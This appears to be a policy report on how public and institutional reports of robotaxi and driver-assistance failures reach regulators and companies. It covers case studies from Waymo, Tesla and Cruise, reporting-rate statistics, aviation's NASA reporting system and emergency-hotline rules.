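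The 2023 petition also shows that even a persistent petitioner can fail for good reason. It concerned Teslas that allegedly sped up by themselves, rather than automated driving. The petitioner blamed an electronic flaw and asked NHTSA to reconsider a similar petition it had already turned down. Officials checked the theory against complaints and data from Tesla, found nothing to support it, and concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. The drivers may well have described the acceleration accurately but been wrong about its cause.

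### Flooded streets in Atlanta

In May 2026 a passenger recorded a Waymo car driving into floodwater, and Waymo paused its service. Waymo had already known about the problem for a month, so the video may not have caused the pause.

On April 20 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Waymo stopped its service there. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and still not stop the car, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The recall came about a week before the storm that flooded Atlanta on May 20.

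Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at a local newspaper, was in a Waymo car that afternoon. By her account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the car tried to pull over for safety but entered a flooded church parking lot and got stuck, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for several minutes. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) reports that other people filmed an empty Waymo on North Avenue with water up to its headlights.

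Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta and several Texas cities, and resumed in Atlanta the following week. It would almost certainly have suspended service even without the videos, because it knew it had to recover a car from the water, and it had paused in San Antonio after an incident with no passenger in the car to film it.

Knudsen's account was more useful as a test of the recall. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been "temporarily waylaid". Readers couldn't tell from that description that a car had driven into deep water at normal speed with a passenger in it, twice in one trip if the parking lot counts. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, although such alerts were only one of the things it monitored. When the newspaper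 asked how a car would cope with a burst water main, which no weather service can forecast, Waymo didn't answer.

The problem came back on November 18, 2026, when several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked this storm in advance and taken some cars off the road before it paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked the junction of Oak and Cole Streets (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). The company had evidently become more careful about when to send its cars out, but some of them still couldn't cope with deep water.

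### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has stopped to let children on or off. In 2025 Austin's school district complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses about 20 times, according to Infobae. Cameras on the buses had recorded the violations. Waymo voluntarily recalled its software that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board later opened an investigation into the incidents.

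Of these cases, this one has the clearest link between an outside report and a change to the cars. A smooth illegal pass causes no crash and may not stand out in the company's data. Waymo might have found the problem eventually, but the district could show that it kept happening.

The violations continued after the recall, and the district could detect them because its buses drove the same streets every school day with cameras running. A passer-by who films one robotaxi driving past a bus has no practical way to check whether later software is any better.

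### What the successful cases share

In the table, "official response" means a main step that a regulator or the company took after the reports, though not always the first step.

| Case | Who reported | Official response | What changed | Did the problem return? | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom braking | Tesla owners | Investigation about three months after complaints began to rise | Two software updates, no recall | Reports fell to a handful | Probably, since Tesla had far more reports than NHTSA |
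| Full Self-Driving violations | Owners, journalists, police | Investigation in October 2025 | A fix at one intersection | Not known | Possibly, because of the crashes |
| Cruise on crosswalks | Bystanders with video | Investigation in October 2023 | More space for pedestrians, by Cruise's account | Cruise shut down | Not known |
| Tesla robotaxis, June 2025 | Riders and others with video | Questions within three days | Nothing made public | New speeding claims in 2026 | No known change |
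| School-zone petition | One petitioner | File opened after 16 days | Nothing yet | Decision pending | Too early to say |
| Sudden acceleration petition | One petitioner | File opened in June 2023, petition denied in December 2026 | Nothing | No defect found | No change |
| Atlanta floods | A journalist riding in the car, bystanders | Waymo paused service within days | A temporary pause | Yes, in November 2026 | Almost certainly |
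| Austin school buses | The school district | Recall in December 2025 | New software | Yes | Perhaps, but later |

The school district and the Maryland police achieved the most, and both reported a failure that kept happening in one kind of place. Waymo could not easily dismiss 20 illegal passes as an isolated error, and Tesla knew which intersection to examine. Such reports also give engineers a specific problem to fix, which is easier than making the cars more cautious around pedestrians in general.

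But both were institutions with staff, some standing and a reason to keep watching, so it is hard to know how far ordinary residents could copy them. A group of neighbours could log every time a robotaxi ignores the same stop sign. That list would probably be more useful than any single clip, but someone at the company or the regulator would still have to read it.

Neither a fast response from regulators nor alarming footage reliably leads to a change. The June 2025 videos got NHTSA's attention within three days, but no one outside Tesla can identify a change that resulted. The Cruise clips helped prompt a federal investigation, but the recall addressed a different fault. In both cases, each video showed one incident, and only the company had the data to show how often such incidents happened.

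## How far can counts of public reports be trusted?

A company can search its recordings to find out how often its cars make a mistake. Outsiders usually have only a count of reports, which depends on whether people report problems as well as on what the cars do. If complaints about robotaxis double in a year, the cars may be driving worse, they may be driving twice as far, or more people may have learned where to complain.

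### The reporting equation

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = miles driven × events per mile × chance that someone reports an event

An event is whatever the reports are about, such as a robotaxi running a red light. Regulators and residents mostly want to know the events per mile, but they see only the reports. The numbers in this example are imaginary:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
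|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 30 million |
| Events per million miles | 20 | 10 |
| Events | 200 | 300 |
| Chance that someone reports an event | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 20 | 60 |
| Reports per million miles | 2 | 2 |

The cars ran half as many red lights per mile in the second year. Neither the number of reports, which tripled, nor the number of reports per mile, which stayed the same, reflected this improvement. Residents could still fairly say that they had more to put up with, because the total number of events rose from 200 to 300.

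Outsiders often don't know how many miles the cars drove or how likely an incident was to be reported. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, and NHTSA warns that its published crash counts are therefore not adjusted for either. Nobody records how many people saw a robotaxi run a red light and didn't report it.

### Why the chance of a report varies

The number of public reports can fall even if the cars don't improve, because people report what seems unusual to them. When robotaxis first arrive in a city, a car that hesitates at a green light may prompt a call to 311. Two years later, the drivers behind it may just go around it.

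News coverage can push reports up again. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a video of a Waymo car in the way of an ambulance spread widely after the mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026. Some residents who had never thought of reporting a robotaxi may have started then. Organised campaigns can have a larger effect. If a neighbourhood group asks its members to report every honk, the count may triple in a week, even if every report is true.

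Counts also depend on who is watching. Police and fire officials made 31 of the 73 complaints that Austin had tracked by December 2024, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Police reported three Waymo incidents on a single day in October 2024, when the city had a big football game on a Formula 1 weekend. In at least two of them, the car ignored officers. This failure can only happen where officers are present, so counts of it depend partly on police schedules.

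Several people may report the same event, and one person may report it several times. Even the federal crash data contains duplicates, because companies file updates and sometimes more than one company reports a crash. In one Austin case from February 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo filed a new version only to correct the type of automation, so counting both versions would count one crash twice. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, but says that a missing or incorrect field, such as the VIN, can make the identifier missing or wrong.

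Witnesses can also misidentify the car. Tesla uses Model Ys as robotaxis, and a bystander may not be able to tell one from a privately owned Model Y. NHTSA found that even some companies had misclassified their own systems, labelling driver assistance systems as ADS or the reverse.

It is harder to tell whether software or a human was in control. In another February crash in Austin, an Avride test car stopped at a crosswalk, then its safety operator switched off the automation and began to reverse. The report, as Platform Aeronaut reproduces it, still lists the ADS as engaged. That is consistent with the federal order, which covers the 30 seconds before a crash, but a reader who looked only at that field would blame the software.

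Remote staff make this even harder to see from the street. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A parent's report of only the robotaxi would have been accurate but no help in comparing robotaxis with human drivers.

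### What people choose to film

Videos are more convincing than written complaints, but counts of them have the same weaknesses. In *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) studied automated-driving mistakes that rarely appear in crash reports, such as weaving within a lane or braking sharply to avoid a collision. They searched five video platforms in English and Chinese and collected 490 drivers' videos. After removing repeats and unclear footage, they had 277 clips, each showing one mistake. They describe the systems as Level 3 but name Tesla as an example, even though its Full Self-Driving is Level 2.

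Of the 277 clips, 118 showed a risky lane change or a wrong choice of route, 85 showed unsteady lane keeping, 55 showed emergency braking and 19 showed a broken traffic rule. These counts can't show how often any mistake happens per mile, or even which is the most common. Drivers chose which moments to upload, and the researchers acknowledge that people may prefer to show the system's faults rather than their own. The researchers also searched for words such as "fail", "wrong" and "crash", and then left out many videos of normal driving.

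The reports are better evidence of where the systems make mistakes. The researchers found that lane-changing and routing mistakes were associated with rural roads, unclear lane markings and highway forks, and engineers can test those associations.

The study also suggests that many near misses go unreported because people miss the signs. The researchers showed people clips that ended 0.4 seconds before a mistake and asked what might happen next. Viewers expected an emergency in only 61 of 189 responses. A passenger looking at her phone will probably miss more signs than these viewers, who were watching for trouble.

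### Estimating missing events from two lists

An analyst can sometimes compare two separate lists of reported events to estimate how many events nobody reported. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that in one month a city has 40 reports of robotaxis blocking streets, the company has 60, and 12 events are on both lists. These numbers are imaginary too. Together the lists contain 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different events. Of the 60 events that the company knew about, the city had heard of 12, or 20%. If the city hears of 20% of all events, its 40 reports must come from a total of about 200:

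40 × 60 / 12 = 200

That leaves 112 events that neither the city nor the company knew about.

The calculation depends on some strong assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same streets, dates and kind of event.
- Every report is of a real event, and the analyst has recognised every match. If she finds only six of the 12 matches, perhaps because witnesses gave the wrong time, the estimate doubles to 400.
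- An event's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other.
- All events have a similar chance of getting onto at least one of the lists.

The last two assumptions usually fail because some events are much more serious than others. People notice a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, so it will probably be on both lists, while one that blocks a driveway for four minutes may be on neither. Serious events therefore account for most of the matches, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

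The same imaginary reports show how large the error can be when the analyst separates them by severity:

| | City reports | Company reports | On both lists | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Minor | 30 | 44 | 4 | 330 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 12 | 350 |

The separate estimates add up to 350, compared with 200 from the combined lists. Separating the events helps but leaves few matches, so one more match among the minor events would cut their estimate from 330 to 264.

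Two such lists would be hard to keep independent in Austin, because city staff pass reports on to the companies. Waymo told Axios in 2024 that it was aware of every incident sent to the city. If a company adds the city's 40 reports to its own 60, its list grows to 88 different events. All 40 city reports then match, so the formula gives 40 × 88 / 40 = 88, and the analyst would conclude that the company had missed nothing.

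The federal investigation of phantom braking in Teslas has a similar problem. Tesla's 25,731 reports and NHTSA's 1,182 complaints came to 25,900 without duplicates. If all the duplicates were between the two lists, about 1,013 reports were on both, and the formula gives a total of roughly 30,000. The real number is probably higher, because an owner annoyed enough to write to the government has probably written to Tesla as well, and NHTSA can pass complaints to the manufacturer.

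### What New York learned from duplicate reports

Duplicate reports inflate a simple count, but they can also show how readily people report. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used duplicates to study 223,416 requests New Yorkers made about street trees between mid-2017 and mid-2020, along with reports about streets and water in Chicago.

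A neighbourhood with few reports of fallen branches may have healthy trees or residents who don't call. The researchers separated these possibilities by looking at what happened after the first call, which shows that the branch exists. If ten more people report it within a week, residents there report readily. If nobody else does for a month, they probably don't, and the branch may have been there for some time before the first call.

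The researchers started counting just after the first report and stopped when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after a fixed period of up to 100 days. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

reporting rate = further reports / days of observation

Suppose the city inspects three fallen branches 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report of each, and gets three further reports in total. That is 3 reports over a total of 60 days, or 0.05 reports a day for each branch. If people report at that steady rate from the moment a branch falls, the first report takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 days on average. The analyst has to leave out the first reports because every branch on the list has one by definition.

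The full model also accounted for the kind of problem, the tree's condition and size, and incidents that drew no further reports. The researchers removed repeat calls by the same person and tested the method on storms, for which they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

People reported dangerous trees much faster than other problems, but the delay also depended on where the tree was. The estimated delay for a hazardous tree of average size and in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between individual neighbourhoods.

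Denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods, and those with more graduates, tended to report faster, though each link was modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population was associated with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. Liu and colleagues don't claim that it caused the higher rate.

The researchers didn't measure language. Someone who speaks little English may well find a complaint form difficult, but areas with more Hispanic residents reported slightly faster than others, so guessing the size of any language effect from a census map would be unwise.

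The study also found a problem with using raw counts to judge how readily people report incidents. Neighbourhoods with more reported incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates.

Robotaxis are harder to study this way because most of their mistakes are over in seconds. A fallen branch stays put until others pass and report it, but a car that cuts across a crosswalk is soon gone, so a near miss with one witness produces no duplicate reports to count. The method might work for a car that blocks a junction for two hours, if the city records duplicate calls. It also needs witnesses who report independently, so a neighbourhood chat group that urges everyone to call would distort the result.

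The New York figures can't be used to correct counts of robotaxi complaints either, since people may report problems with cars quite differently from problems with trees. But they are a good reason not to assume that a district with few complaints has few problems.

### Austin's log and federal crash reports

Austin's public log lets readers compare what people told the city with what companies told NHTSA. The log listed 31 incidents for 2026 when the Dallas Observer first published *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* on May 15.

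Companies filed at least 14 federal crash reports for Austin from January to April, and probably more. Platform Aeronaut reproduces 12 of them, eight from Avride and four from Waymo. Tesla had at least two more, both in January. Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes a crash between a stopped robotaxi and a city bus, and Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) describes a car that hit a fixed object at 9 mph.

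| | Austin's log | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January to mid-May | January to April |
| Count | 31 incidents | At least 14 crashes |
| Who reports | Residents, police, firefighters and other city staff | Companies |
| Events covered | Anything people think is worth reporting, including near misses and blocked streets | Crashes that meet the federal criteria |
| Main omissions | Events that nobody reported to the city | Anything without an impact |

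The log and the federal data mostly record different events, so the log isn't twice as complete. In one federal report, a Waymo car ran over a flat wooden object at 2:19 in the morning and needed towing (Platform Aeronaut has the text). Few residents would have been there to see it. The Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in March hit nothing, so that incident didn't belong in the federal crash data.

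The log seems to contain few collisions, although they are the obvious place to look for an overlap. The city recorded two collisions involving driverless cars in 2024, while The Texas Tribune found fewer than two dozen in the federal data for that year. If the federal data included both of the city's collisions, the city had heard of about one in ten of those in the federal data.

School buses show how much both sources can miss. The log had two reports in 2026 of cars failing to stop for a bus's stop arm. The school district's police issued 25 tickets to Waymo between August 2025 and early March 2026, using evidence from their own operation rather than calls to 311. The periods differ, so the two counts don't give a precise rate, but anyone relying on the log alone would have underestimated the problem. The federal crash reports would not have included the pass on January 12.

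The federal count also depends on companies' reporting habits, and a company that reports more than it must will look worse than one that doesn't. In March, according to Platform Aeronaut, a van rolled gently into the back of a stationary Avride car, causing no damage or injuries. Avride filed a report, though the order doesn't appear to require one for such a contact.

To try the two-list estimate, an analyst would have to limit both lists to collisions and then match them. The public version of a federal report may give the time to the minute and the make of car, but it leaves out the day and the street. The analyst could probably match some crashes, but the city's log has so few collisions that one matching error could change the estimate a great deal.

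### Comparing companies and years

Counts are a poor way to rank companies. Waymo had 60 federal crash reports in Austin from June 2025 to early 2026 and Tesla had 15, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* (2026). But Waymo had 200 cars and Tesla had fewer than 40, so Waymo had about 0.3 crashes per car, compared with at least 0.375 for Tesla. Most of Tesla's cars also had human safety monitors, who may have prevented some crashes.

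Miles would be a better basis than cars if the companies published their total miles, including those driven without passengers. Fortune (2026) compared Tesla's Austin crashes with about 700,000 paid miles. With the 14 crashes reported by then, the rate was one every 50,000 miles. But robotaxis also drive without passengers. If Tesla's cars were empty for 47.9% of their miles, as Waymo's have been in California, the same 14 crashes would amount to one every 96,000 miles, a rate almost 50% lower.

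Trends are just as hard to read. Austin's log held about 73 incidents in December 2024 and, according to The Austin Chronicle, 248 around the start of May 2026. Of the 248, 31 were from 2026, which leaves about 144 for the nearly 13 months in between, or 11 a month. The rate fell to about seven a month in 2026. Waymo's cars may have improved, or residents may have become used to them and stopped calling. Nobody can tell which from the log without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how likely people were to report an incident.

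Reports also seem to have come in faster after the March shooting. The log grew by 18 entries in the about eight weeks after The Texas Tribune's March 9 count, compared with at most 13 in the ten weeks before it. The ambulance video, a larger fleet or chance could explain the increase.

Federal figures can also mislead simply because recent reports are missing. NHTSA reported 118 ADS crashes nationwide for January 2026, 88 for February and 31 for March, according to the Dallas Observer. Many of the March reports probably weren't in yet, which would help explain the fall of almost two-thirds from February. Companies have until the middle of the next month to report minor crashes, and NHTSA needs time to publish them.

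Reports are much more useful for showing that a kind of failure exists, because that doesn't require a rate. Waymo told Axios in 2024 that its cars could stop when police used appropriate hand signals. That October, two uniformed officers with lights and sirens on had reported that a Waymo car yielded to neither of them. In March 2026, firefighters spent several minutes trying to wave a line of Waymo cars through a junction near the shooting, but the cars didn't move until responders contacted the company. A few well-documented cases like these are enough to show that the cars can't be relied on to follow human directions, even if nobody knows how often they fail.

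A lack of public reports proves much less. NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride on May 6, 2026, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin in which its cars changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid things in their way. NHTSA's notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), cites company crash reports as the reason and lists no complaints from the public.

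## What keeps a reporting channel working?

Some people who saw Avride's crashes may not have known whom to tell, or may have given up on NHTSA's complaint form, though possibly none of them wanted to complain. A report is useful only if the witness finds the right channel, completes the form, feels safe sending it and reaches staff who can act on it. If each of these four steps succeeds for 80% of the reports that reach it, only about 41% get through. Replies and published results also affect whether people report again.

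### Finding somewhere to report

Someone in San Francisco who sees a robotaxi run a red light can report it to NHTSA, two state agencies, the city, AV Watch or the company, but she may not know about any of these options.

Even fire crews can have trouble reaching a driverless car's remote assistants, and passers-by are unlikely to do better. Crews led by Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb, may have to guess how to immobilise a car, open its doors or contact its assistants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Dwiggins wants companies to adopt one standard procedure.

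A sign on the car would probably help witnesses more than another web page. Many lorries carry a "How's my driving?" sign with a phone number and a short vehicle number. With the same sign on a robotaxi, a witness would know whom to call and which car to name.

Staff who receive reports also need a suitable category to file them under. San Francisco's traffic management centre at first flagged complaints about driverless cars as "unplanned stops". Complaints surged after Waymo removed its safety monitors from the cars in June 2024, and the city's transport agency created a category called "Driverless Car Incidents". Wilkins (2026) recounts this in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, using records that the magazine Fast Company obtained. Without such a category, an analyst would have to pick out robotaxis from all other stalled vehicles.

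### Completing the form

A witness to a near miss usually knows the time, the place and what happened. NHTSA used to require a VIN as well, and Texas requires the company's contact details, which a witness is less likely to know. Agencies could ask for these details without requiring them.

Correcting a report can also be difficult. In January 2023, NHTSA (2023) sent someone a copy of their complaint and asked them to return it by email or fax with any necessary edits. Twelve days later the person replied, "I am unable to fill out this form online. Is there another way?" One exchange can't show how often this happens, but NHTSA risked losing details it wanted about a complaint it had already received.

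A witness's phone could supply some of the details in a report. Waymo's app already adds a timestamp to riders' feedback, and a public web form could offer to add the time and location in the same way. The witness would need to be able to correct both, since she may not report the event until she gets home.

### What aviation does about fear

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

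The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which can't punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976, with most of the funding coming from the FAA.

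Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to ASRS. They give their names, and analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may phone to ask questions. If a hazard looks urgent, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then remove the details that identify the reporter and send them a stamped slip as proof of receipt. They also add many reports to a public database and publish a monthly newsletter of lessons from them.

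The slip is valuable because reporting brings limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that she broke it, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. This protection doesn't apply if the event was deliberate, criminal or an accident in the legal sense, if it showed that she wasn't competent to fly, or if the FAA has found another violation in the past five years.

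ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began. NHTSA received an average of 58,350 complaints a year, even though far more people can submit them, since any driver can complain. The comparison is a little unfair, because aviation professionals learn about ASRS in training and get something in return for reporting. Still, it suggests that people will report many events that hurt nobody if the terms are good.

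Bystanders, such as a pedestrian on a crosswalk, don't need the immunity because they have broken no rule. The people in robotaxi services who most resemble pilots are safety operators and remote assistants, such as the remote assistant in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus's signals were off. An owner who looked away from the road while using a driver assistance system is in a similar position. All of these people might well report more if they had some protection from punishment.

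Bystanders would benefit more from a channel that is independent of the state and the companies. A state that has promoted robotaxis might be slow to publish evidence against them, and a company has an interest in how it classifies complaints. A university or another outside body could receive the reports, as AV Watch does, but regulators would have to agree to read what it forwards. NASA has had that kind of arrangement with the FAA for fifty years.

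A reporting channel for driverless cars can offer only part of the confidentiality that ASRS does. ASRS can remove the date and flight number because its reports are mainly used to learn about types of hazard. Investigators of a robotaxi incident need the exact time and place to find the recording, and those details may be enough for the company to recognise the witness on its own video. An agency can withhold the witness's name and phone number, but it can't promise that the company won't identify them.

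### Anonymous reports and false ones

AV Watch and the California DMV accept anonymous reports. Anonymity probably brings in witnesses who would otherwise stay silent, but it also makes it easier to submit jokes, guesses and invented events. Some people have a motive to exaggerate. Ride-hailing drivers and their unions, who fear for their jobs, protested outside San Francisco's City Hall before a March 2026 hearing on Waymo, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. Opponents of robotaxis may also be the people most willing to report real failures, so it would be a mistake to discount their reports.

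The main drawback of bad reports is the staff time they take up. Suppose a short anonymous form attracts 1,000 reports, of which 300 are usable, and a strict form attracts 200, of which 160 are usable. If each report takes ten minutes to screen, the short form needs about 167 hours of work and the strict one about 33. The agency gets 140 more usable reports for 133 more hours of work, or a little under an hour each. That seems worthwhile if one of them reveals a fault in every car in a fleet, but not if the agency has no one to read them and the good reports go unnoticed among the bad.

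Too many well-meant reports can strain the people who respond to them, as emergency services already know. If a Waymo passenger doesn't respond to the company's remote staff, its protocols often require the staff to call 911. Austin's responders call these cases "sleepers" and recorded 99 of them in Waymo's first nine months there. A commander with the county's ambulance service told the Los Angeles Times that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. The callers are right to be cautious, because a passenger could be having a heart attack, but the crews who respond may be needed elsewhere.

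False reports about robotaxis are easier to catch than false reports about most other things. If the company's records show that none of its cars was within a mile of the reported junction, staff can close the case in minutes, provided they trust the records or can check them. The best compromise between anonymous and named reports is probably to ask for a name and phone number and keep them confidential, as ASRS does. An agency could still let bystanders leave both out.

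### Whether an answer leads to another report

NHTSA warns people that it can't answer every complaint. In January 2025, San Francisco told residents more bluntly, on its page *Report autonomous vehicle incidents*, that staff would collect and review their reports for data analysis and that "No immediate action will be taken". These honest warnings let people know not to wait for a call, but they also give busy people a reason not to report again.

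The best evidence on what keeps a reporting channel working comes from FixMyStreet, a British website that sends residents' reports of potholes, broken streetlights, rubbish and similar problems to the local council. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017) analysed 399,364 observations from the site in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*. They found that people whose first report succeeded were 57% more likely to send a second. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have reported again, a 57% increase would raise that to about 31.

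The researchers couldn't assign good and bad experiences at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. For example, councils that fix problems quickly may serve neighbourhoods where people report more anyway. Success also meant that the council dealt with the problem, not just that it replied. So the study can't show that NHTSA would get 57% more repeat complaints by answering everyone.

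Replies may still matter more for robotaxis than for potholes, because people can't see a software update the way they can see a filled pothole. A cyclist who reported a robotaxi for braking late, like the Tesla owner with the gravel road, won't know whether his report made a difference unless somebody tells him.

Replying personally to a year's complaints, at five minutes each, would take about 4,900 hours, or only two to three full-time staff. Automatic messages could cover most other updates, such as when an investigator opens a case, links it to others or closes it. The hard part is having something true to put in these messages, which depends on the screening.

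### Emergency hotlines

A slow reply is a nuisance to someone reporting a near miss, but it can be dangerous when a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance. Companies have separate hotlines for police, firefighters and dispatchers. Waymo's hotline failed badly on December 20, 2025.

That day a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, which summarises the March hearing. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes.

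City dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times that night. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, testified that the company kept them on hold for long periods, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at least one call involved a 53-minute wait. Wilkins writes that all 31 calls "went unanswered", which goes further than Carroll's testimony and doesn't fit KTVU's account of a caller who eventually got through. CBS News reports that the city made proper contact only after the mayor called the company himself.

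Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the "communication gaps". It said the stalled cars had sent a surge of requests for remote help, which also delayed answers on the hotline. The company said about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide. Even if all of them had worked only on San Francisco that night, each would have had more than 20 stalled cars. The event that made the hotline necessary also overwhelmed it, so a company that staffs its hotline for an average evening will probably be unable to answer calls promptly when many cars stall at once.

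The trouble also occurs outside blackouts. Since 2024, calls from the city's traffic management centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes, according to Wilkins. That figure covers whole calls, and Waymo's staff may have spent part of some calls moving the car, but 20 minutes is still a long time to block a bus lane.

At the hearing, Waymo described changes to its driving software, more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city can't tell in advance whether the hotline could handle another blackout.

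California has since turned some of this into law. Companies must give emergency workers a dedicated 24-hour phone line and fit their cars with two-way voice links to remote staff, as FOX 11's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* explains. They must also respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A later law, SB 1246, will require companies to notify local governments of systemwide failures and provide technicians on site. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, but most of it takes effect only on July 1, 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

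A bill in the US House of Representatives, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would apply the 30-second standard nationwide. Kevin Mullin, a congressman from San Mateo, announced it on July 28, 2026. KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026) quotes him explaining that the hotline would be for public officials. A resident with a blocked driveway would therefore still have to call ordinary customer support.

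*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) sets out the bill's terms. Companies would have 90 days from enactment to open the hotline. Officials could order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars would have to comply within two minutes. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency crews, and could seek civil penalties from companies that broke the rules. Mullin had introduced the bill by July 31. It doesn't appear to have become law, and in early November Legal 500 described federal legislation on the subject as still to come.

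Answering within thirty seconds is a good standard only if the person who answers can act on the report. A company could meet it by having an employee take a message while the car stays where it is. The two-minute limit for clearing an area is stricter in this respect because it applies to what the cars do.

### Screening and investigation

NHTSA also needs staff with enough time to consider the complaints it receives. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, examined this in 2015, after NHTSA had failed for years to recognise a deadly fault in General Motors' ignition switches. The auditors found that one employee did the first screening of all complaints, about 78,000 in 2014, and set roughly 90% of them aside. Over 250 eight-hour days, that employee would have had about a minute and a half per complaint. The auditors also found that some staff who interpreted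 statistical tests of manufacturers' data had no training in statistics.

NHTSA accepted the audit's 17 recommendations. In a 2023 follow-up, the Inspector General credited the agency with reorganising its defects office and modernising its data systems. But he found that the office still often missed its own targets for finishing investigations and didn't consistently follow its own process for deciding which problems were most urgent. Owners may have to wait years for a case to finish, as they did for more than four years in the phantom braking case.

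NHTSA lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025, largely because employees accepted the Trump administration's offers to leave. Its small automated vehicle team was also cut. The agency doesn't appear to have published how many of those who left had screened complaints, or whether screening has slowed. It still uses complaints, which supplied most of the incidents behind its October 2025 investigation of Full Self-Driving. But it's hard to tell what the smaller staff has missed, because the public database doesn't distinguish complaints that were overlooked from those that weren't worth following up.

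Publishing the outcome of each complaint would help keep a reporting channel working. NHTSA posts complaints and Austin posts its log, but neither routinely publishes what happened to each report. A short entry would be enough, such as "duplicate", "could not identify the car", "recording did not support the report" or "company changed its software". Researchers could then check whether the agency closes one kind of complaint too readily, and witnesses could see that staff had made a decision.

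### Five ways to test a channel

No regulator appears to publish a full set of figures on how well its channel for driverless cars works. Five measures would cover most of it, although an agency or company could make each one look better than it should:

| Measure | Definition | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | Reports that identify one event and one car, or enough for the company to find the car, divided by all reports received | A strict form scores well by turning people away |
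| Time to reply | Median time from the report to the first reply from a person who has read it | Staff leave out the reports they never answered |
| Time to decision | Median time until staff investigate the report, refer it or close it with a reason | Staff close difficult cases early |
| Early complaints | Confirmed defects that at least one earlier complaint described, divided by all confirmed defects | Vague complaints look prophetic afterwards |
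| Planted reports | Test reports that reach the right staff with the right classification, divided by all test reports sent | Staff learn to recognise the tests |

The first measure needs a companion figure for people who start the form and abandon it, as bystanders without a VIN once had to.

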